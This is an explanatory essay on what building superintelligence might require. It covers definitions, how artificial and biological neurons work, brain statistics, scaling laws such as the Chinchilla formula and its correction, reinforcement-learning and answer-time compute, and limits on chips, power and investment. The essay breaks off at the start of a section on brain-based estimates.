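# What superintelligence would require: data, large neural networks and the comparison with the brain

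## Superintelligence, neural networks and what counts as a prerequisite

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Some definitions also require it to outperform large organisations of experts. Researchers disagree about what building it would take. Some point to enormous datasets, very large neural networks or more computing power, others to new learning methods or AI systems that do AI research. Many appeal to the human brain, the one network that everyone agrees is intelligent, but draw different conclusions from it. Judging between these views requires some definitions and a basic account of how artificial and biological networks work.

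### Two definitions of superintelligence

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes it as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field of interest. It doesn't specify whether "humans" means individuals or groups working together. A system that outperformed the best chemist, the best lawyer and the best programmer, each at their own work, would arguably meet the definition.

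*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a stricter definition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already exceed people at many things, so the group expects the first AGI to be superhuman in some areas. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. For example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts might spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, perhaps ten times faster. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because with later technology they might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

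The Legg-Hutter score is a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. No computer can run the agent with the highest possible score, so Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as a guide. On this measure, intelligence is a continuum with no natural stopping point at the human level.

The requirements for superintelligence depend on how it is defined. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Under that definition, developers might reach superintelligence by coordinating many capable systems, none of them much larger than an AGI would need to be. The requirements for the individual network are higher if superintelligence must be one intellect that outthinks any person.

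### Necessary, sufficient and accelerating conditions

"Superintelligence needs more data" can mean several things, which people often confuse. A condition is necessary if nobody could build superintelligence without it. It is sufficient if nothing else is needed. It accelerates progress if developers could build superintelligence without it but would take longer. Only a necessary condition is a prerequisite in the strict sense.

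These claims need different evidence. If networks had improved steadily for ten years as developers made them larger, that would be good evidence that size accelerates progress. It would support the claim that size is sufficient only if there were reason to expect the trend to continue to superintelligence. It would hardly support the claim that size is necessary, since another method might reach the same level with a small network. A single superintelligent system with a small network would refute the claim that size is necessary, but not the claim that it is sufficient.

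Necessity also depends on the methods available. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has since fallen by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, the requirement shrinks about 59,000-fold in ten years. The amount of computing needed in 2012 was therefore necessary only with the methods of that time, and any figure for the computing that superintelligence "requires" likewise applies only to methods like today's.

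Genewein and colleagues describe four possible paths from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, a change of paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The paths can run in parallel. If two of them would each work alone, neither is necessary.

### How an artificial neuron works and how training changes it

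An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps. Each artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

Take a neuron with two inputs, 1 and 2, and weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The sum is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) = 1. This is positive, so the output is 1. (In practice most neurons also add an adjustable constant, which the example leaves out.)

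If the right answer for these inputs is 2, the squared error, which measures how far off the neuron is, is (1 − 2)² = 1. Training by gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For this neuron, the rate of change is 2 × (output − target) × input, which is −2 for the weight of 0.5 and −4 for the weight of 0.25. The minus signs mean raising the weights will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weights rise to 0.6 and 0.45. The output becomes (0.6 × 1) + (0.45 × 2) = 1.5, and the squared error drops from 1 to 0.25. Another step brings the output to 1.75. The weight on the larger input moves further each time because changing it affects the output more.

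A large network does the same with billions of weights, or parameters. Its neurons form layers, each layer's outputs feed into the next, and the chain rule of calculus gives the rate of change for weights deep inside. Without the bend in the function at zero, any number of layers would reduce to one layer of weighted sums. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematics, points out that university calculus courses teach all of this. The size of the networks, however, was unprecedented for mathematicians and statisticians.

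Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with pretraining. They divide a very large body of text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one quarter gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Developers can use so much text because nobody has to label it, since the next token is the right answer.

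Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. Developers reward good results, and the model learns by trial and error. A model might attempt a mathematics problem eight times and solve it twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. A basic form of the method makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. In principle this can take a model beyond what people have written down, but only where something can judge the result.

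Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so the weighted sum in the example takes three FLOP (two multiplications and an addition). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, if every prediction uses every parameter. A network with a trillion (10¹²) parameters and ten trillion (10¹³) training tokens then needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. FLOP measures the total work, while FLOP per second measures speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 1,900 years to train this network, and 20,000 such chips would take about five weeks.

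### The biological neuron and the size of the brain

A biological neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. *Spiking Neural Networks and Their Applications* describes four main parts: the dendrites, branches that receive signals from other cells; the cell body, which combines those signals; the axon, a fibre that carries the output away; and the synapses, the contacts with other neurons. If the combined signal crosses a threshold, the neuron fires an action potential, a brief electrical pulse of roughly constant size. At most synapses, this pulse triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into a narrow gap, and these act on the receiving cell, as *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* explains. Depending on the synapse, they make that cell more or less likely to fire.

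Synapses also change in strength, often depending on how active they are. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* describes this plasticity as the source of the brain's ability to learn and remember. Synaptic strengths resemble the weights of an artificial neuron, but the two kinds of neuron are only partly alike. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024), in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, call a neuron that merely adds up its inputs a simplified model, because real neurons combine signals in more complex ways.

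Mordecki sets the usual figures for brains and artificial networks side by side, and himself calls the comparison crude.

| Measure | Human brain | Largest artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 86 billion (8.6 × 10¹⁰) | not given |
| Adjustable connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters |
| Language met while learning | 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood | about 10¹³ words or tokens |
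| Power | about 20 watts | megawatts, over months of training |

By these figures, a brain has between 100 and 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest neural networks have parameters. Mordecki cites a study only for the number of neurons, so the other figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. They liquefied tissue from four men's brains, stained the neurons' nuclei so that they glowed green, and counted the nuclei in small samples (the method is described in Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*). Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four brains only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion, with 95% confidence. He found one other whole-brain study, which used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. Its data put the average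 between 61 and 73 billion. Differences in age, sex and brain weight do not clearly explain the gap. Lent (2025), a member of the 2009 team, defends the original number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stresses the difficulty of post-mortem brain research, and recommends caution in using such estimates.

The dispute matters little for a comparison with machines, because even the highest and lowest estimates differ by less than a factor of two. The location of the neurons matters more. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. The cerebellum makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass and is best known for its part in coordinating movement, yet anyone who uses the total as a measure of intelligence is mostly counting its neurons. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language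 and planning heavily depend, has about 16 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

Synapse counts have the opposite problem. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues, 2003) gives a total of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, but only for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports a very similar average of 1.64 × 10¹⁴ from the brains of five young men. These measurements support the lower end of the range in the table. Reaching 10¹⁵ requires adding an estimate for the rest of the brain or assuming a much denser cortex. The table therefore combines a neuron count for the whole brain with a synapse range whose measured part covers only the neocortex.

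The figure of 20 watts is less controversial. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* equates it to about 400 kilocalories of food a day, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts. Over twenty years, a brain at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, as much as a one-megawatt computer uses in three and a half hours. This comparison favors the brain a little, because developers can copy a trained network as often as they like, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

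### The brain as proof, as measure and as design

People call on the brain in arguments about AI for three purposes, and it is quite possible to accept one and reject the others.

The most modest argument from the brain is that intelligence can be built. A physical network of cells produces human thought, so at least one arrangement of matter can do it, and engineers may find another. This argument requires evidence that thought depends on physical processes which a machine could reproduce or replace, but it doesn't depend on any of the numbers in the table. Because the brain operates at the human level by definition, it can show that AGI is possible but not that superintelligence is. Extending the argument to superintelligence requires reasons to think that machines would surpass the human level. Genewein and colleagues offer several: with more computing, digital systems can work faster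 and hold more in working memory, and developers can copy everything one system has learned.

Others use the brain to estimate how large a network, or how fast a computer, would have to be. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, for instance, gives estimates of the brain's speed that run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, a thousandfold range. Even with accurate figures for the brain, nobody knows in advance how many parameters do the work of one synapse. The argument also requires some reason to think that engineers will be about as efficient as evolution was. A machine could be smaller than the brain if they are more efficient, and would have to be larger if they are less efficient.

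The brain can also serve as a design to copy. For example, *Introducing principles of synaptic integration in the optimization of deep neural networks* attributes the limits of artificial networks largely to how much they simplify real neural circuits, and suggests that restoring some of the missing mechanisms could bring them closer to animal intelligence. Using the brain this way requires evidence that a particular feature contributes to intelligence and isn't just a by-product of how living cells work. The most direct test is to build networks with and without the feature and compare them on the same tasks. A clear success would show that the feature helps, but showing that superintelligence requires it would also mean ruling out other ways of achieving the same effect.

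### What researchers expected in 2012 and 2013

Researchers ranked the possible ingredients differently before large neural networks dominated the field. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about them: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied. The full results appeared in a book in 2016, though a copy posted online in 2025 can make them look more recent.

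Survey respondents chose which approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and could pick as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience, with 42.0% each. Artificial neural networks received 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3%, large datasets 35.5% and methods not yet known 32.5%, while 17.8% of respondents thought that no method would ever contribute. The groups broadly agreed, except on emulating a whole brain in software, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors.

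These percentages reflect which approaches were in favour at the time and are weak evidence about prerequisites. Müller and Bostrom attach little importance to the particular options on their list, and they included the question partly to make people think about what such a machine would involve before estimating when it would arrive. An approach that "might contribute the most" need not be necessary or sufficient. The question also concerned roughly human-level machines rather than superintelligence. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

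Most current views on what superintelligence requires fall into four groups. Some researchers hold that more data, larger networks and more computing are enough, and they rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a network's error from these quantities. Others use the brain as a benchmark to estimate how large the machine must be. Critics argue that present systems lack a capacity the brain has, such as lasting learning from new experience, and that growth alone will not supply it. A growing number of people in the field expect AI systems to do the remaining research, so they think developers need only build systems good enough to take it over.

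## The view that more data, larger networks and more computing are enough

The case for this view starts from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers plan a project as if the amount of computing were fixed, so writing expert knowledge into the program looks like the best way to improve it, and at first it works. Then computing gets cheaper, and a program designed around expert knowledge can't make much use of the extra computing.

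Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

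He advises building in methods of discovery and leaving the contents of the mind to learning. He doesn't discuss superintelligence or claim that any existing network only needs to be larger. Someone could accept everything he says and still believe that the right learning method is missing.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, drew a bolder conclusion from a single system, OpenAI's new language model GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. Although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, GPT-3 could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way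 to do well on all the data. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, holds that intelligence needs several different algorithms, and that researchers have to invent each one before they can scale it.

Researchers still dispute why larger networks gain new abilities. Branwen suggests that a large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions, and that the ones that only memorise are learned fastest, so a small network with little data never moves beyond memorising. But GPT-3's training text contained far too many sums to memorise. A part of the network that stored them all would have to be enormous, while a part that adds can stay the same size however many sums there are. On his account, with enough examples, a procedure for addition becomes the simplest way to predict the text. Branwen expects the same to happen with logic and causal reasoning.

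The narrowest version of this view, that enlarging pretraining is enough, has lost ground. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) quotes the remark in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* as an example of misplaced confidence. Genewein and colleagues write that enlarging pretraining alone will not produce even AGI, but they defend a broader version in which developers also scale reinforcement learning and the computation used for each answer. They expect that effective compute and model size can grow by a few more orders of magnitude in the coming years. Because they would count millions of fast copies of a human-level AI as a superintelligence, they think the most important question may be whether developers can sustain this growth for long enough.

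The economics site Econlib published a more sceptical defence in early 2026. The essay argues that Sutton was right about the direction, citing AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by self-play and surpassed systems built on expert knowledge. But it considers scaling alone unlikely to lead to superintelligence, because people still have to find better designs and training methods. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that a better general learning method does not refute the bitter lesson. That is a fair reading of Sutton, but it weakens the claim, because if "scaling" includes new learning methods that researchers invent, then data, size and computing are no longer enough by themselves.

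### The formula behind the claim

Most of the quantitative evidence concerns how well a network predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest over 16 billion, and each learned from somewhere between 5 and 500 billion tokens. The team then fitted this formula to the final errors:

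L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the average error per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/Nᵅ is the error added by the network's limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the error added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With α = 0.34, ten times as many parameters divide A/Nᵅ by 10^0.34, or about 2.2.

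To test their findings, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives its error as follows:

- Size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.0835
- Data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.1632
- Error: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of about 14% would have this error. The floor of 1.69 corresponds to a probability of about 18%.

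If only the network or only the data grows, the one that stays fixed eventually limits how far the error can fall. Making the network ten times larger with the same data lowers the size penalty to 0.0382 and the error to 1.891. Another tenfold increase would lower the error by only 0.021, less than half as much as the first. Even an infinitely large network would have an error of 1.853, because the data penalty would be unchanged. With the original network and ten times more data, the data penalty falls to 0.0856 and the error to 1.859. Even with unlimited data, the error could not fall below 1.773.

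### How to divide a larger budget

Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so increasing either one tenfold takes ten times as much computation. A developer with ten times the computation could also make both the network and the dataset about 3.2 times larger. The table compares these options, using the published constants and a later correction.

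| Change from Chinchilla | Training computation | Error, published constants | Error, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times the parameters | 10× | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| 10 times the tokens | 10× | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 3.2 times each | 10× | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 10 times each | 100× | 1.814 | 1.886 |

With the published constants, spending the whole increase on data beats the even split. This contradicts the main recommendation of Hoffmann and colleagues, which was to double the data whenever the network doubles. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the constants fitted those points badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the data exponent in the paper had worsened the fit. The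 corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's training, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

With the corrected constants, the even split is the best of the three ways to spend ten times the budget. Network size and data are balanced when a little more computation would help equally if used for either. In the formula, this happens when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla the two products are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so it was already close to balanced, and increasing only the network size or only the data would upset that balance.

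Developers had previously followed different advice. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show that a language model's error falls smoothly as size, data and computation increase, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. It also found diminishing returns when only size or only data grew, but it recommended using most of any additional computation to increase size. With ten times the computation, the network should be 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, with 175 and 280 billion parameters, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

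Hoffmann and colleagues trace the mistake partly to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for reducing the size of training steps) for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look less effective than they were. Many of the networks Kaplan's team trained were also very small. Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training data. It did better on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

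Later work supports the advice to grow the network and the data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with computation raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). When the exponents α and β are nearly equal, this power is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. With the corrected constants, a thousandfold larger budget would lower the ratio by only about 16%. The ratio does depend on the method, however. For diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining a noisy version of it, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents but recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann's rule, with a correspondingly smaller network.

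The rule of twenty tokens per parameter also no longer reflects how developers build commercial models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers now train smaller networks on far more data because smaller networks are cheaper to run. A model's parameter count has therefore become a poor indicator of how much computation was used to train it.

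The formula is good evidence that enlarging a network helps, but much weaker evidence about a network thousands of times larger than any in the fit. The corrected constants imply that halving the removable part of the error, everything above E, takes about fifty times the computation if size and data stay balanced. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula as forecasters would use it, by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The formula described the original data well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve that their formula left out. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, treats it as obviously true "at some level" that larger models with more computation get better, but warns that the practice is less simple than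 people assume.

### Prediction error and capability

The formula has no term for performance on the tasks people want done. Marcus has made this argument since 2022, saying that the smooth improvement has been in predicting words, which he doesn't consider the same as comprehension. He adds that scaling laws are observations, like the long decline in the cost of computing, and may stop holding at any time. As evidence he pointed to Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which according to Musk used 15 times the computation of Grok 2 and still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Those errors date from February 2025 and are little evidence of what later models can do, but the point about the formula doesn't depend on them.

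Branwen had already offered an answer, which he summed up as "the last bits are deepest". He measures error in bits per character of text. A program that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each character, and learning how often each letter and space occurs reduces this to about 5. Learning which words exist saves another bit or two. At about 2 bits, the program's sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2, its text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. The figure for people is about 0.7 bits.

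By the end of training, the remaining errors are ones that take understanding to avoid, and each adds almost nothing to the average error. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" for someone named Janelle lowers that average by less than 0.02 bits per character of text, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Keeping track of whether somebody in a story is alive or dead lowers it even less. To predict text as well as people do, a network would have to get all of this right, including the plots and the arguments. On this account, a small improvement in prediction late in training can reflect a large gain in ability.

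The argument is persuasive about the end point but much less so about how networks would get there. A network that predicted every text as well as a person could hardly do so without something that deserves to be called understanding. But a late improvement might come from memorising more obscure facts rather than from better understanding, and the average error doesn't distinguish between the two. Branwen raises this doubt himself, and adds that training might need more text than exists or that the performance of current architectures might level off. He thought GPT-3's success had weakened these doubts, but he admitted that nobody could say which abilities the next drop in error would bring.

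Under the stricter definition, a superintelligent system must excel at virtually all tasks, so a good average isn't enough. Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans, published in January 2026, in which increasing scale raises average quality roughly in proportion while unexpected failures persist. A user who sees only the average can't tell where the gaps are, and tends to run into them where help is most needed. The model is theoretical and doesn't prove that real systems must behave this way, but it shows that average quality can improve steadily while weaknesses remain.

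### Scaling reinforcement learning

Part of the answer to Marcus is that developers now reward models for completing tasks as well as training them on prediction. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computation they use.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measures what this computation buys. Every 100 training steps, the team gave the model 1,000 problems that it had not trained on, let it make 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of correct answers. This pass rate followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of computation:

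R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R is the pass rate after computation C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. M is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. (A and B are not the constants of the same name in Hoffmann's formula.) In a made-up example, a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1, and M is 10,000 hours of computing on one chip. The model reaches 40% after 10,000 hours and about 56% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase, to a million hours, raises it only to just under 60%.

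The ceiling matters for the scaling view because, if every training recipe has one, more computation will carry a model only up to it, and developers will need a better recipe or a better starting model to raise it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at a scale few research groups can afford. Before the plateau, a simpler law, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, fits about equally well. Both laws matched the data they were fitted to almost perfectly. They also gave reliable forecasts up to about twice the computation for mathematics and for scores averaged across subjects, but coding and planning were noisier.

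A factor of two is weak evidence. A pass rate can't rise above 100%, so a law that adds equal steps forever must eventually fail, and we can't tell from the early data where it will. The 2025 experiment also drew its test problems from the same kind of material as its training problems, so its curve measures how well a model learns a given kind of task. It doesn't show how much of the skill carries over to other kinds.

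### Computation at answering time

A developer can also let a trained model use more computation on each answer, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning first or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running a network takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. At that rate, a network with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Training Chinchilla took 420 million times as much computation, so a company could use thousands of times the usual amount on one hard problem and still use far less than training requires.

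How much this helps depends on the problem. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a reliable check can recognise a correct solution. Ten attempts will then produce at least one correct solution 40% of the time, and a hundred will do so 99% of the time. If the chance per attempt is only one in ten thousand, a hundred attempts will succeed just 1% of the time. Without a check, there is no way to tell which of the hundred answers to keep. Marcus noticed that companies mostly demonstrated the method on mathematics and programming, where software can verify results, and he doubted that it would work as well in the open-ended real world.

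Some of the results in those fields have nonetheless been striking. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check line by line. They describe such results as possible today only at high cost. But the cost is falling quickly. They cite a 2025 estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and a 2026 estimate that the factor is 13. The drop reflects competition between companies as well as better chips and algorithms.

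On a fixed budget, a larger network also can't reason for as long before answering. A network ten times larger costs about ten times as much per token, so it can generate only a tenth as many tokens for the same money. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect model sizes to grow more slowly than before. If so, building very large networks is one of several ways to use computation, which counts against treating size as a prerequisite.

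### Why brute search fails

Genewein and colleagues argue that brute search fails in practically every realistic domain, including chess, although Sutton's use of chess as an example can give the impression that enough search will solve anything. If each position allows thirty moves, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 6 × 10¹⁴ positions. Each further move multiplies that number by thirty, so ten times the computation isn't enough to look even one move further. Many planning and scheduling problems grow in a similar way, and people solve them with heuristics, rules of thumb that discard most possibilities without examining them.

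On this account, progress comes largely from searching more efficiently, because a program that can estimate which positions are promising can ignore nearly all the others. This is a serious objection to the idea that computation alone is enough, but it leaves much of Sutton's position intact because he pairs search with learning. Computer Go programs learned to judge positions through self-play, which uses computation to produce heuristics. People still had to invent the learning method, but the programs could then learn from their own games because the rules of Go always determine who has won. Many of the tasks that a superintelligence would have to master have no rules that determine success so clearly.

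### Tenfold growth a year

The scaling view also depends on computing power continuing to grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate this growth from three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, a rate that has held for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms add a factor of about three a year, the saving already seen with AlexNet. The product of the three is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten.

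The product of the first two factors is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs over the last decade. The algorithmic factor is less certain. A more recent estimate is six, which would double the overall rate to about 22 times a year. These studies also measure only the fall in the computation needed to match earlier models. An algorithm that cuts this computation to a third does not necessarily make new results possible at the same rate.

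Better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, investment for 38% and hardware for 17%, so nearly half of what advocates call scaling comes from inventing better methods. According to Genewein and colleagues, these were mostly many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, which makes it more plausible that they will continue. Still, a forecast based on the tenfold figure assumes continued progress in research as well as in investment and hardware.

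Growth in effective compute doesn't translate directly into growth in intelligence. Tenfold growth a year would produce only steady progress if each new step in capability requires several times more computation than the last, but exponential progress if capability rises in proportion to computation. Genewein and colleagues leave open which will happen. The corrected formula suggests that ten times the computation removes about a third of the removable prediction error, which is worthwhile but far less than a tenfold gain. A thousandfold increase in actual computation would also require roughly thirty times the parameters and thirty times the data, and people don't write nearly fast enough to supply that much text.

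### Chips, power and money

A chip's speed depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic, because it has to fetch the network's parameters from memory to produce a token. If a network has a trillion one-byte parameters and the memory delivers eight trillion bytes per second, fetching them takes 0.125 seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the arithmetic takes only 0.002 seconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 98% of the time. Operators reduce this waste by answering about sixty requests at once, using each parameter they fetch for all of them. Spreading the network over several chips also helps, but the chips must then exchange intermediate results over links that are slower than their own memory. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data can take up most of the time, and that returns will diminish unless engineers develop better memory and connections.

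These limits already influence how large a network a company can sensibly offer. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that Nvidia's current systems, which link 72 chips, can easily serve networks of many trillions of parameters. These mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token but have to keep all of them in memory. Networks of that size suited the training computation of 2024. The computation available in 2026 would justify tens of trillions of parameters, which most installed machines could not serve efficiently. The commenter expects Google's newest chips to ease the problem from late 2026 or early 2027, but does not expect enough of Nvidia's larger systems to be available until around 2029. These dates are one commenter's estimates, but they illustrate how a shortage of hardware for running a model can limit its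 size even when the hardware for training it is available.

Power will become harder to find if growth continues at its recent rate. Genewein and colleagues take current investment in energy and gigawatt-scale sites as a sign that growth could continue until the end of the decade. One gigawatt would run fifty million brains at 20 watts each. If investment keeps growing 2.5 times a year, and energy efficiency improves only as fast as computing per dollar, power use will also grow 2.5 times a year. A company that started with a one-gigawatt site would need about 244 gigawatts six years later, roughly half the average electricity consumption of the United States. Chips might become more efficient faster than this, but they would have to improve much faster to reduce that requirement substantially.

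Investment in AI faces a similar limit. In early 2026 Econlib wrote that private AI investment in the United States could exceed 100 billion dollars a year. Even from this low starting point, growth of 2.5 times a year would bring spending to 24 trillion dollars after six years and 61 trillion after seven, about twice the country's annual economic output. AI might enlarge the economy enough to pay for some of this, and Genewein and colleagues regard the size of those returns as a major uncertainty. But the investment trend of the last decade almost certainly can't continue for another full decade.

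Effective compute would keep growing even if yearly investment stayed level, because better hardware (1.5 times a year) and better algorithms (3 times a year) would together multiply what each dollar buys by 4.5 every year. Over ten years that comes to about three million times, compared with ten billion on the full trend. The hardware gains are getting harder to sustain, since Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chip improvement at its historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Nearly three quarters of the remaining growth would have to come from better algorithms that people or machines have yet to discover.

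## The view that the brain shows how large the machine must be

Forecasts of computing growth are useful only to someone who knows roughly how much computing power superintelligence requires. Scaling laws can't be used to find that figure, because they predict error rather than ability. The brain is the obvious place to look, since it is the only human-level intelligence available for study and researchers can estimate how much calculation it does. If a machine of the same capacity could match the brain, engineers would know how much more computing power they need.

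### The argument in four steps

1. The human brain is a physical network.
2. It is intelligent.
3. A machine with comparable capacity could be intelligent too.
4. A larger machine could be more intelligent than any person.

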